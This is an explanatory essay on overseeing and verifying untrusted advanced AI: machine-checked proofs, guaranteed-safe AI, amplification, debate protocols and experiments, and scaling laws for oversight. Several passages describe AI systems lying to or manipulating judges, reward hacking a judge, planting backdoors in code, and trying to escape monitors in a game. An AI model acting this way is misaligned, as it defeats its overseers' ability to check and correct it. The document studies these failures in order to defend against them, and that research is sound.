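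Suppose an untrusted superintelligence offers two factors for a 600-digit number. Anyone can multiply them, and no amount of persuasion will make a wrong pair give the right product. Unlike a committee's judgement or a guard's loyalty, this protection does not weaken as the capability gap grows. Nobody has proved that factoring is as hard as it looks, but checking the factors would be easy even if factoring turned out to be easy.

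Checking answers has two limits. First, a number has only one set of prime factors, so the system has no choice about what to send, but most problems have many acceptable answers. A hostile system could choose among thousands of working bridge designs for reasons of its own. Second, a correct answer can still cause harm, so verifying it doesn't show whether people should have asked for it. If an AI found a fast way to factor large numbers, people could confirm within minutes that it worked, but much of the encryption that protects bank transfers would no longer be secure.

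### Machine-checked mathematics

Proofs, like the factors of a large number, are easier to check than to find. Proof assistants, which are programs in which people write a theorem and its proof as computer code, make use of this. Lean, the best known, has a small core that accepts a proof only if every step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. The core applies the same rules whether a student or a superintelligence wrote the proof. A hostile system could exploit a bug in the core, so it is important to keep the core small.

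Without a proof checker such as Lean, checking a proof takes experts. In February, OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) presented its model's attempts at ten research-level problems and acknowledged that their correctness was hard to establish without expert review. By August, according to Quartz (2026), the company had released solutions to ten longstanding problems, with Lean proofs of all ten. None of the proofs used "sorry", the word Lean users write to mark a gap they haven't proved yet.

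On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released far more results, in 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model that it had given roughly 4,000 problems. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that the papers form 372 families of related results and that an average result took about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro's thinking. But only about 42% of the main results had Lean proofs, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). In two months the share of results with machine-checked proofs had fallen from all to fewer than half, because the model was producing mathematics faster than anyone was formalizing it.

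OpenAI warned that some of the results without Lean proofs could contain errors, and described the manuscripts as raw research data. In its announcement, *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, OpenAI set out procedures for revising the papers and said it had consulted an independent group of mathematicians. The group has not endorsed the findings, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*.

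The warning proved justified within a day. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that a sign error had invalidated an argument in one paper and a construction that two others relied on. Lean catches this kind of error in any fully formalized proof, because a step with the wrong sign doesn't follow from the one before. Infobae reports that other papers in the release needed corrections for flaws that invalidated their conclusions.

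Three withdrawals out of 722 is a small number, but it includes only the errors people found in the first day. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, expected most of the results to be right or fixable and some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. He worried mainly about the results without Lean proofs. He also wanted OpenAI to publish the thousands of problems its model had failed to solve, which would help outsiders judge how often the model succeeds.

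### What a Lean proof leaves unchecked

When Lean accepts a proof, the formal statement follows from Lean's rules, but somebody still has to read that statement and decide whether it means what people intended. Suppose a bank wants a proof that its software never lets an account fall below zero, and a programmer represents the balance as a natural number (0, 1, 2 and so on). Lean's subtraction on natural numbers stops at zero, so 3 − 5 gives 0. Lean will accept a proof that the balance never becomes negative, even though the software lets customers withdraw money they don't have.

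In most of mathematics this risk is manageable because the statement is much shorter than the proof. A mathematician who wants to rely on a machine-checked theorem can read the statement and the definitions it uses, and skip the proof, even if it is hundreds of pages long.

Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, show that an AI asked to translate a wrong proof into Lean can return a correct proof instead. They gave ChatGPT a true claim, that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1, with a deliberately wrong proof. The proof factored the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which equals −1 at x = 0, where the original expression equals 1. ChatGPT returned a working Lean proof with the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1). The Lean code confirmed the claim but did not reveal the error in the written proof.

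They found similar differences in OpenAI's September proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids. The proof claims that a smooth flow can break down in finite time, and OpenAI published a Lean version alongside the paper. At one point the paper bounds a function using four more derivatives of its input than of its output. The closest Lean result needs five, so it is weaker, and it rests on a different calculation. Elsewhere the two versions use different bounds and arguments.

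Bastounis and colleagues do not claim that the paper is wrong. Hansen thinks the Lean code solves the Navier–Stokes problem but by a different route from the paper, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up*. OpenAI replied that its models may have found two distinct proofs. The Lean code therefore gives a reader good grounds to accept the theorem, but no added reason to trust a particular lemma in the paper.

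Bastounis and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can always resolve the ambiguities of ordinary mathematical writing, and that the task is harder than the halting problem. Like the theorem about detecting harmful programs, this result concerns every possible text, so mathematicians can still check one translation carefully.

A proof can also be correct without being understood. A colleague reported that one mathematician could not follow the manuscript about one of his favourite problems. And people can check a proof only if they can see it. In late October OpenAI announced that its model had proved that Yang–Mills theory, a framework that underlies particle physics, has a sound mathematical basis. According to Hindustan Times, the company held back the 1,147-page proof while five physicists decided what to do with it, so outsiders could not check it.

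These cases suggest that people can use an untrusted system's mathematical results, provided that they formalize the results, read the formal statement and rely on nothing else in the text. Ordinary mistakes got through wherever people skipped one of these steps, even though nobody has evidence that OpenAI's model was trying to deceive anyone.

### Extending proof to the physical world

Some researchers want to verify the safety of machines in the physical world, much as Lean verifies proofs of theorems. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by David Dalrymple and colleagues, sets out a family of approaches in which a system comes with a numerical guarantee of safety. The guarantee requires three components. A safety specification is a property that people want the system to satisfy. A world model describes how the system's surroundings behave and what its actions could cause. A verifier establishes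 that the system meets the specification in that world model.

Suppose an untrusted AI writes a braking program for a train. The specification requires the train to stop before a red signal. In the world model, the train travels at up to 40 metres per second, its brakes take two seconds to engage, and they then slow it by 0.7 to 1.1 metres per second every second. The program starts braking 1,300 metres before the signal. In the worst case, the train covers 80 metres before the brakes engage and then 40²/(2 × 0.7), or about 1,143 metres, while it slows down. It stops after 1,223 metres, so the verifier accepts the program, and nobody needs to know why the AI wrote it that way.

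The example also shows where each component can fail. A train that never leaves the station satisfies the specification. The railway can add requirements for punctuality and comfort, and the full list for a train is probably short. For a system that runs a hospital or advises a finance ministry, nobody knows how to write a complete list, and a powerful optimiser may sacrifice whatever people left out.

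The world model is probably the hardest component to get right. If wet leaves reduce the train's minimum braking rate from 0.7 to 0.5 m/s², it needs 1,680 metres to stop and runs 380 metres past the signal. The proof is still mathematically valid, but it assumed the wrong braking rate. Dalrymple and colleagues want the model to include every future effect that bears on the specification and, where feasible, to err on the side of caution. They add that it needs only enough detail for the specification and the setting, not a description of the whole world.

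Caution helps, but it limits what a system can do. If engineers assume the worst about the brakes, trains must brake earlier and run more slowly, and if they assume the worst about everything, the trains won't run at all. Engineers can at least measure the worst case for brakes, but no one has an equation for the worst way voters or financial markets might respond to a policy. A superhuman planner creates a further danger because it searches a vast number of plans for the ones that score best in the model, and some of those score well only because the model is wrong. The search therefore finds the model's mistakes systematically, whereas a train meets leaves on the line by chance.

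A verifier that checks proofs is reliable, but it can handle only what someone can prove, and very little can be proved about a large neural network. A more promising approach is to have the AI write an ordinary program and a proof that the program is safe. The AI does the difficult search for both, and a small checker only has to check the proof. This suits braking programs and computer chips much better than an AI assistant that talks to people.

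The 2026 literature suggests the programme was still at an early stage. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) sets out a vision for the next generation of agents, based on learned models that a computer can formally analyse. It points to encouraging partial results, including learned models whose errors can be measured and methods that guarantee an agent's improvements are safe under stated conditions. *Towards Safe World Models* (Yu, 2026), a survey of 163 works, mainly warns that accurate predictions don't make a world model safe. Errors can also enter through the system's observations, memory, planning or actions, and later updates can make them permanent.

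Since 2024, AI has made one component, writing long formal proofs, much easier, as the Lean releases show. This removes little of the difficulty for systems in the physical world, because a proof assistant can check whether a proof follows from a world model, but only experiments can show whether the model is right.

### Tasks that resist checking

Many of the tasks people would most want a superintelligence for have no quick test. If it recommends a strategy for ending a war, people can't tell from the outcome whether the advice helped, because luck and opponents' decisions also affect the result. A strong chess player's strange moves can earn trust through results over thousands of games against similar opponents, but a country can't go through the same war again with a different plan.

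Delay makes the problem worse. A pension reform might look successful for twenty years and then fail. People could promise an oracle a reward once the result is known, as Armstrong and O'Rourke's designs require, but they need the advice now, and most of those involved would have retired by the time the result was known. A reward that far away would also give the system a reason to care about the distant future, which the short episodes in those designs are meant to prevent.

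Armstrong and O'Rourke suggest a partial remedy for choices without an obvious right answer. If an oracle recommends one research project from a list, a funder could support it along with another project chosen at random, and reward the oracle according to how much better its choice turned out. The comparison removes some of the effect of luck from the judgement. The method works only for decisions that people can make many times and where mistakes are tolerable, which rules out decisions such as whether to go to war.

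The funder's judgement of which project did better can be entirely subjective. This makes the method far more widely usable, but it changes the system's incentives. An oracle whose reward depends on a number benefits from getting the number right, whereas one whose reward depends on a person's opinion benefits from choosing whatever that person will like. A more capable system will also be better at telling a sound project from one that merely impresses.

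People could still split a large task and check the parts that allow it. For a proposed bridge, a computer can verify the load calculations, and accountants can compare the cost estimate with the final bill. Whether the town needs the bridge depends on what its residents value and how they will live in thirty years, and nobody has a formal statement of that for a verifier to check. Someone has to judge it, perhaps after hearing two AI systems argue opposite sides.

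## Judging answers that humans cannot check alone

Few councillors could follow a superintelligence's full reasoning about whether their town needs a bridge. Researchers in scalable oversight look for ways to let weaker overseers reliably judge stronger systems. Their main proposals have strong AI systems examine the work of other strong systems, so that a person only has to judge small pieces of it.

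### Splitting a question into easier ones

In 2018, Paul Christiano, Buck Shlegeris and Dario Amodei described a method called amplification, for when a person can't answer a question directly but can split it into easier ones and work out the answer from the replies. A councillor deciding whether to build a bridge might ask how many people would cross it, what it would cost to maintain, and how much a ferry would cost instead. An AI system answers these questions, and the councillor combines the replies into a recommendation. Developers then train the system to give that recommendation directly. The improved system can answer harder sub-questions, which lets the councillor take on harder questions, and the cycle repeats.

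The system can also split each sub-question. If every question splits into ten, three levels of splitting produce 1,000 small questions. A person who spent 15 minutes on each would need 250 hours, but someone who trusts the system's replies reads only the ten at the top level. According to *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019), the research group Ought studied a related idea called factored cognition, in which people split a difficult task into pieces that each take a manageable amount of time.

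Amplification depends on the person asking the right questions and the system answering them correctly. Suppose a conclusion depends on 1,000 small answers, each with an independent 0.1% chance of being wrong, and any error ruins it. The conclusion then has a 0.999^1000, or about 37%, chance of being right. A hostile system could also place one false answer where the person is least likely to look, and the basic method doesn't reward anyone for finding it.

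### Two systems argue

Debate, which grew out of work on amplification, gives a second system a reason to look for the false answer. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, set out the rules:

1. Two AI systems see a question, and each states an answer. They may give the same one.
2. They take turns making short statements, up to a limit.
3. A judge reads the exchange and picks the system that gave the most true and useful information.
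4. Training rewards the winner and penalises the loser by the same amount.

After training a system through debate, developers can use its opening answers without running the rest of the debate, because a system that had to defend its answers in training should have learned to give ones that survive criticism. Developers can also use the same model for both sides, which keeps the debaters evenly matched.

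Irving and colleagues base their debate method on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". In their example, two debaters argue over where someone should go on holiday. Alice suggests Alaska and Bob suggests Bali. Alice replies that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that an express service takes two weeks. The debaters never list all the advantages of both places. If Alice switched to Hawaii halfway through, she would be admitting that Alaska was not the best answer, and she would lose. The judge therefore follows a single line of argument, and each debater has an incentive to steer it towards the other's weakest point.

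Debate is quicker than amplification for some questions. If two debaters, Alice and Bob, argue over which of 1,000 destinations is best, and a judge can compare any two, Alice has to open with the best one, because otherwise Bob would name a better one and win. Amplification that repeatedly splits the list in half would take about ten levels to find it. Debate also doesn't need a person who can think of the right sub-questions, because an opponent finds them.

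### A disputed total

Suppose a ministry's ledger has 1,048,576 payments, and Alice claims a total that is £10 too high. Bob, who has added up the ledger, disputes it. A judge doesn't have time to add it up but can read any single row. In each round, Alice divides the disputed rows into two halves and states a total for each. The judge checks that the two totals add up to her previous figure, and Bob picks the half he considers wrong. Two correct totals can't add up to a false one, so at least one of Alice's is always false.

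After 17 rounds, eight rows remain. They contain £14, £9, £22, £5, £31, £8, £17 and £12, which add up to £118, but Alice has committed herself to £128. The last three rounds might go like this:

| Round | Alice's totals for the two halves | Her previous figure | The half Bob disputes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 | £50 and £78 | £128 | The last four rows, which really total £68 |
| 19 | £39 and £39 | £78 | The last two rows, which really total £29 |
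| 20 | £17 and £22 | £39 | The last row |

The judge opens the last row, finds £12 instead of £22, and Alice loses. The judge has done 20 simple additions and read one row. Reading the whole ledger at one row per second would have taken 12 days without a break. A ledger of a billion rows would need ten more rounds.

If Alice had stated the true total, she could have given true totals in every round, and Bob would have lost whichever half he picked. Her best strategy is therefore to be honest from the start. This holds only if the judge sees the real ledger in the last round and Bob can tell which half is wrong. If Alice could forge the disputed row, the debate would not show who was right. Bob can easily find the wrong half here because he can add up both halves himself.

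### What a weak judge can verify in theory

Irving and colleagues estimated how far this could go using complexity theory, the study of how much computing different problems require. They replaced the human judge with a program limited to polynomial time, meaning its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. The table shows what such a judge can decide with different kinds of help.

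| Class | Problems it contains | Help the judge needs |
|---|---|---|
| P | Those a computer can solve in polynomial time | None |
| NP | Those where a "yes" answer has a proof that a computer can check in polynomial time | One written proof |
| PSPACE | Those a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes | One powerful prover to question, or two debaters who play perfectly |
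| NEXP | Those where a "yes" answer has a proof that may be exponentially long and take exponential time to check | Two powerful provers who cannot communicate |

A debate with one statement works like a written proof, so it lets the judge settle questions in NP. When Bob may reply, the judge can settle a harder kind of question, whether Alice has a statement that beats every possible reply. Each further statement adds another layer, and a debate of polynomial length covers all of PSPACE, which includes perfect play in a Go match with a limit on its length. A novice who could not judge a single move can still count the score after two perfect players finish the game.

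A judge can verify just as much with one prover by asking questions that the prover can't predict. Suppose an untrusted prover tells a colour-blind judge that one of two balls is red and the other green. The judge hides them, tosses a coin to decide whether to swap them, shows them again and asks whether they were swapped. If the colours differ, an honest prover is always right. If they are the same, the prover has to guess, and has about one chance in a million of guessing correctly 20 times in a row. Adi Shamir proved in 1990, building on work by several others, that random questioning of this kind lets a polynomial-time judge verify the answer to any PSPACE problem, with a tiny chance of error. Theorists write this result as IP = PSPACE, where IP stands for interactive proof.

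By this measure, a judge who questions one prover skilfully gains nothing by adding a second debater who hears everything. But in practice, Shamir's method requires the judge to translate the problem into algebra and ask about randomly chosen values, which nobody knows how to do for the bridge. In a debate, Bob finds the weak point, and the judge only has to understand the last sub-claim.

László Babai, Lance Fortnow and Carsten Lund proved in 1990 that two provers extend the judge's reach to NEXP if they cannot communicate (MIP = NEXP, for multi-prover interactive proof). Proofs in this class can be too long for the judge ever to read. The judge can ask one prover for several entries in the proof and the other prover for just one of them, without telling either what the other heard. The provers may agree on a story beforehand, but if it isn't consistent throughout, their answers will sooner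 or later clash. Police question suspects in separate rooms for the same reason. If the provers could talk during questioning, they would act as a single prover, and the judge would be back to PSPACE. **Here the second system adds power only because it is isolated from the first.**

Theorists believe, but have not proved, that NEXP is larger than PSPACE. All these theorems assume provers or debaters with unlimited computing power and a judge who never makes a mistake. Irving and colleagues call the comparison an analogy and don't expect real AI systems to solve everything in PSPACE.

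In theory, however, judging a debate may take little human time. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) finds that the number of parts of the transcript a judge has to look at can grow as slowly as the logarithm of the problem's size. Making a problem a thousand times larger then adds only a small fixed number of look-ups.

### Where the analogy strains

Human judges make mistakes. If Alice opens with a false statement that the judge already believes, even a good argument from Bob may not change the judge's mind. Irving and colleagues suggest majority votes, training for judges, or avoiding questions that people judge badly. Debaters could also try to manipulate the judge, as Yudkowsky did in his role-plays as a confined AI. If Alice tries this, Bob has a reason to expose it. Irving and colleagues doubt that one short sentence would be enough to take over a person's judgement, so keeping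 statements short gives Bob time to object. But his objection would come too late if the first successful manipulation freed the system.

Chance creates a different problem for debate. Suppose Alice and Bob debate a forecast that depends on thousands of random events, such as next year's harvests. Alice could predict an outcome for each event that looks plausible by itself, while the complete forecast is extremely unlikely. Bob can't point to any single prediction that is wrong, and Irving and colleagues left open how to design a debate that would catch her.

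### When nobody can find the flaw

In the ledger example, Bob wins because he can locate Alice's error. In 2020, Beth Barnes, who later founded METR, described what happens when a debater can't do this. This "obfuscated arguments problem" had already appeared in experiments.

Factoring is a clear example. Suppose Alice claims that a 600-digit number is prime, when it is really the product of two 300-digit primes. Both debaters can use the Miller–Rabin test to learn quickly that the number is not prime, but the test does not reveal its factors. Alice divides all the smaller numbers into ranges and claims that no range contains a factor. At least one of her claims is false, but Bob can't tell which without factoring the number, which isn't feasible at this size. He picks a range at random, Alice divides it again, and they repeat this until one number is left, which almost certainly isn't a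 factor. Alice doesn't need to know where her own error is. Factors are good evidence from an untrusted system because they are hard to find, but here that difficulty helps Alice defend a false claim.

A judge could settle this dispute by running the Miller–Rabin test, but most disputes have no such quick test. The judge also could not just believe Bob when he says there is a flaw somewhere, because he could say the same about any honest argument that is too long to check in full. The PSPACE result does not capture this problem because it assumes debaters with unlimited computing power, who could factor the number.

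### Replies to obfuscation

In 2023 Jonah Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras proposed doubly-efficient debate, in which an honest debater needs only a modest amount of computing, however much the liar uses. Alice must write out her complete argument, down to steps a person could judge, so that she can't hide a flaw behind a summary. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) explains that for software, she would have to document how and why every part works. The method assumes that such an argument exists and is short enough for Alice to write out. It also gives up much of the benefit of debate, which was that nobody had to produce the full argument.

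Prover-estimator debate keeps the summaries but changes Bob's job. Alice, the prover, splits her claim into a few sub-claims, and Bob, the estimator, estimates the probability that each is true. Alice picks one and says whether Bob's estimate is too high or too low. She then splits that sub-claim, Bob gives new estimates, and Alice earns a reward if the new estimates show his earlier one was wrong in the direction she named. In the final round, a human judgement replaces Bob's estimates.

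Bob no longer has to find the flaw. If Alice claims that each of four ranges contains no factor, and Bob knows that one of them does, he can give each claim a 25% chance of being false. Alice doesn't know where the factor is either, so she will probably pick a true claim, and Bob's estimate is off by only 25 percentage points. If she repeats the trick, the error shrinks to about 6 points in the second round and about 0.1 in the fifth, so she gains almost nothing by obfuscating.

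An honest Alice is guaranteed to do well only if she can answer every sub-question that her argument raises and her argument is stable, meaning that small errors in the sub-claims rarely change the conclusion. Brown-Cohen and colleagues measure stability with a number, ρ. If each sub-claim has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the chance that the conclusion changes is at most ρ × ε.

Suppose a drug counts as effective if most published studies support it, and two-thirds of them do. To overturn that majority, at least a sixth of all studies, or a quarter of the supporting ones, would have to be wrong, so ρ is 4. A 1% chance of error in each study then gives at most a 4% chance of error overall. For a chain of 1,000 steps that must all be right, ρ is 1,000. Even with a 0.1% chance of error per step, the upper bound on the overall chance of error is 100%, which guarantees nothing.

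If Alice has only an unstable argument, she loses even when she is right. Brown-Cohen and colleagues consider this the safe way to fail, because the protocol doesn't separate true unstable arguments from false ones. The guarantees also hold on average over many questions, so the judge may be wrong about a particular one. The computation Bob needs grows very fast with the number of sub-claims per round. Its bound includes a factor of 2^(3q) for q sub-claims, which is 4,096 for four and more than a billion for ten. The mathematics is also recent, and the July 2026 version of the paper corrects an error in the main theorem caused by the earlier definition of stability.

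### Attacking sensitive arguments directly

Three co-authors found and fixed that error, then worked with Brown-Cohen on a simpler protocol. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, October 2026) gives Bob two options. He can pick a sub-claim to examine, or show that Alice's argument is too sensitive to small errors, in which case she loses at once.

Suppose a claim counts as true if most of the 99 relevant papers are sound and support it, and Alice says that 66 do. If the claim is false, at most 49 do, so at least 17 of her 66 are unsound or don't support it. If Bob checks one of the 66 at random, he has at least a 26% chance of finding a bad one. With ten random checks, he catches her about 95% of the time. If Alice instead says that exactly 50 of the 99 papers support the claim, a single bad paper would reverse the result, and Bob might have to check all 50. Under the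 new rules, he can win by objecting that the argument is too sensitive to a single error.

When a single paper is still too hard for a person to judge, Alice splits the claim about that paper in the same way. With three levels and ρ equal to 4, each debate has at least a 1 in 64 chance of exposing a lie, so about 300 debates would expose it 99% of the time. Exploring every branch would require checking 970,299 (99³) claims. Alice's argument about factors fails here, provided the rules limit the number of rounds. She would need an enormous number of ranges to cover every possible factor, and one false range would overturn her conclusion.

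Unlike prover-estimator debate, this protocol works on every question, not only on average. It also makes honesty each debater's best strategy, whatever the other does. In prover-estimator debate, Bob's winning strategy can depend on Alice's in complicated ways, which Li and colleagues expect to make training less stable.

They also prove that any protocol that uses human judgement only by asking questions and receiving answers needs on the order of ρ^d questions for an argument with d levels. So no such protocol can do substantially better than theirs. Further progress would require knowing something about how people reach their judgements.

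Scientific conclusions often meet the stability requirement because they rest on many overlapping pieces of evidence, so a few errors need not overturn them. Mathematical proofs usually don't meet it, but a program such as Lean can check them. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that future debaters might have to supply Lean proofs for mathematical sub-claims and argue about everything else. Some important arguments are neither stable nor checkable by a program, such as the case for a plan in which ten people must each do their part. Alice could make her case sturdier with backups or extra tests, but this takes time and sometimes isn't possible.

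### What judges did in experiments

Irving and colleagues ran the earliest test on images of handwritten digits. Two simulated players saw the whole image, and the judge, a small neural network, saw only the pixels they revealed. With six random pixels, the judge named the right digit 59.4% of the time. When an honest player and a liar took turns revealing the six pixels, the honest player won 88.9% of the time. The liar had to choose a false digit in advance, and when it was allowed to change its answer, the honest player won 74.4% of the time.

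In 2024 Akbir Khan and colleagues had language models debate questions about stories that the judges hadn't read. After a debate, model judges answered 76% of the questions correctly and human judges 88%, compared with 48% and 60% without help. Part of this gain came from debaters quoting useful passages, which helps a judge who lacks information more than one who lacks ability. The same year, Zachary Kenton and colleagues tested the harder case, where the judge lacks ability, by having weak models judge stronger ones on tasks that included mathematics, coding and logic. When the judges could see everything the debaters saw, they were not consistently more accurate after a debate than when they answered on their own.

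*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) helps explain this difference. The experiments used 976 programming problems and 120 visual logic puzzles. One model proposed an answer, a critic argued for or against it, and a weaker model judged whether it was correct. In the comparison condition, called consultancy, the proposer defended its answer without a critic. Elasky and colleagues scored the judges with macro-F1, which gives equal weight to recognising right answers and recognising wrong ones.

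In three of five pairings of models, the critic raised the judge's score by 7 to 16 points. In the other two it made no significant difference. Debate helped only when the critic was better than the judge at spotting wrong answers and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of just summarising them. Most of the gain came from judges rejecting wrong answers they would otherwise have accepted. This matters for training because a system rewarded for wrong answers learns to produce more of them. Further rounds of rebuttal brought no measurable gain, so one good critique may be enough. Five pairings are too few to establish a general rule, but developers can test whether both conditions hold before relying on a critic.

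*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, October 2026) reports five experiments in which a total of 507 people judged statements about little-known scientific and technological subjects, such as mirror life. About half of them began with a false belief about the subject. In the debate experiments, one copy of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for a true statement and another argued for a false one, with three turns of up to 100 words each. In the consultancy experiment, a single copy argued for one statement and answered the participant's questions. The table gives the share of correct judgements before and after the debate or consultancy. Guessing would give 50%.

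| Judge and method | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| People, debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| People, consultancy | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Groups of people voting after a debate, weighted by confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% |
| GPT-5.2, debate | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, debate | 85.3% | 79.0% |
| Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, debate | 72.3% | 47.5% |

The 16-point gain for people is statistically significant, but they were still wrong more than four times in ten. They started below chance, so part of the rise may be a drift back towards 50%. Their confident judgements were more reliable. Those made with at least 85% confidence after a debate were right 75% of the time, although only about a quarter of judgements reached that level. An overseer could act on the confident judgements and send the rest for further study.

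The model judges gave mixed results. The gain for GPT-5.2 and the loss for Gemma were significant, but the loss for Claude Sonnet 4 was not. When Carro and colleagues instructed models to start from a false belief, debate reduced Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy from 13% to 8% but raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 4% to 20%. Developers therefore can't assume that a weaker model will benefit from debate as people did, which is a problem because training needs far more verdicts than people can supply. These models were much better informed than the human participants, so we can't conclude from these results that people are better judges in general.

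*Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) proposes a different arrangement, in which two expert models look for the truth together instead of defending fixed sides. Its experiments use only questions on which the two models had already disagreed without prompting, so neither model has to defend a position it would reject. But cooperation removes the competitive incentive that debate relies on. Irving and colleagues considered rewarding both debaters for honesty but rejected the idea, because developers have no independent measure of honesty and the two systems could earn the reward by agreeing on a lie.

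### Training a system against its judge

Most of these experiments asked whether a debate helps a judge once. Training is a harder test, because a system that earns rewards from a judge over many thousands of attempts can learn to exploit the judge's weaknesses, which researchers call reward hacking. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind ran this test in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. They trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition-style mathematics, with a smaller model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, as the judge. They knew the correct answers but used them only to measure the results.

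Without a critic, the rewards kept rising while accuracy fell, because the model learned to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted. Kenton and colleagues then trained the model to play the critic as well, rewarding it for persuading the judge that a solution was wrong. The judge's verdicts stayed reliable for much longer. Accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without a critic and 77.3% when the researchers used the true answers as rewards. Accuracy also didn't fall after its peak, which is more useful than the higher peak because developers can't tell when to stop training if nobody knows the right answers.

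This success depended on limiting each critique to 150 words. Without the limit, the critic wrote longer and longer attacks and won almost every time, because the judge favoured length. Kenton and colleagues think debate training will probably produce this kind of exploitation unless developers restrict the players, but a tight limit can also prevent a critic from explaining a subtle flaw. They report that a similar study by Wells and colleagues (2026) also improved accuracy, but its critic learned to fool the judge with spurious criticisms.

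The gap between judge and system in these experiments was far smaller than the gap between a person and a superintelligence. The trained model began slightly below the judge's level in mathematics and then overtook it. Kenton and colleagues also found that a weaker judge was exploited sooner, though an extra round of debate made up for this.

### Use in the laboratories

Despite this research, Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield reported in October, in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), that there was no documented case of a frontier laboratory using scalable oversight protocols in production. Laboratories don't publish everything they do, so some may use these protocols without reporting it. Li and colleagues also point to a 2025 project that trained a mathematics model with a similar method, in which one model criticised a proof and another criticised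 the criticism. It may be an exception, depending on how closely a protocol must resemble debate and which laboratories count as frontier ones.

Bodkin and colleagues argue that the amount of AI output is already a problem, well before the output becomes too difficult for experts to understand. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google report that AI writes at least 75% of their new code, and human reviewers are struggling to keep up. Debate could reduce how much people have to read, but only if they still know enough to judge the piece in dispute. Bodkin and colleagues therefore propose that staff explain selected work to independent auditors without help from AI. If the staff can't explain it, development of that work would stop until they can.

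## How oversight fares as the gap widens

The debate experiments covered only modest gaps in ability, and nobody can test how well people oversee a superintelligence before one exists. Researchers can still vary the gap between existing models, measure how quickly oversight gets worse as it widens, and extrapolate to larger gaps. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) did this with 14 language models and four games.

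### Rating both sides

In each game, one model plays the overseer and another plays the target, which tries to defeat the oversight. Engels and colleagues had the models play both roles against one another and rated each model separately in each role, because a model that is good at spotting deception may be bad at deceiving.

The ratings use the Elo system from chess, in which the chance of winning depends only on the difference between the two ratings. If the overseer is rated G and the target is rated H, the overseer's chance of winning is 1/(1 + 10^((H − G)/400)), which is 50% when the ratings are equal. Every 400 points the overseer falls behind multiplies the odds against it by ten, so an overseer 400 points behind wins one game in 11, or about 9%, and an overseer 800 points behind wins one in 101.

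To measure general ability, Engels and colleagues used scores from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. These scores use the Elo scale too, but they measure intelligence only roughly, because voters may also reward a pleasant style.

The model that links the two kinds of rating has three stages. Below a certain level of general ability, a system can't really play, and a little more ability makes no difference, just as a slightly cleverer toddler still loses every game of chess. Above that level, game skill rises in a straight line, and the slope is the number of game points gained for each extra point of general ability. At a second, higher level, the line goes flat because there is nothing left to learn. For example, two perfect players of tic-tac-toe always draw, however intelligent they are.

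Engels and colleagues tested this model on a counting game. Two players take turns raising a count by one to four, and whoever reaches 21 wins. A player who reaches 1, 6, 11 or 16 can guarantee a win by always adding five minus whatever the opponent just added. The language models wrote programs to play the game, and their ratings followed the expected pattern, with a few exceptions among the weaker models. The weakest models were about equally bad, the middle ones improved steadily, and the strongest stopped improving once they found the winning rule.

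### Four games

Debate runs for three rounds, and the overseer is the judge. On three of the four question sets, more capable models were better judges but no better at winning as debaters. On the fourth, they were not much better in either role.

In the party game Mafia, five villagers try to work out which player is their secret enemy. The villagers represent the overseers. More capable models played both roles better, but the villagers improved faster than the enemy.

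In Backdoor Code, the target alters a working program so that it gives a wrong answer to one particular input, and the overseer inspects the result. As general ability increased, overseers barely improved, while targets improved quickly. The more capable targets did better only because more of their altered programs worked as planned, and the ones that worked were no harder to detect. This improvement must stop once every altered program works, so the targets' rapid gains might level off. The gains might also continue if much more capable systems learn to hide their changes better, but the tested models showed no sign of doing so.

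In Wargames, one model plays an AI trying to escape from a fictional company, and another plays the monitor trying to stop it. A third model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, narrates and decides who won. More capable models were better monitors but no better at escaping. These results depend heavily on the narrator. The same invented scientist appeared in 12% of the transcripts, so the game probably measured the narrator's habits as well as the players' skill.

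Engels and colleagues recommend forms of oversight that start out in the overseer's favour and in which extra intelligence helps the overseer more than the target. The game Backdoor Code meets only the first condition. Even the most capable targets won no more than about half their games against the least capable overseers, but targets' results improved quickly as their ability increased.

### Many small steps

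Nested oversight divides a large gap in capability into smaller steps. People use a system they trust to oversee a slightly more capable one. If that works, the more capable system becomes the next overseer, and this continues up to the system people want to use. Every step has to succeed, so the chance that the whole process works is the product of the chances at each step.

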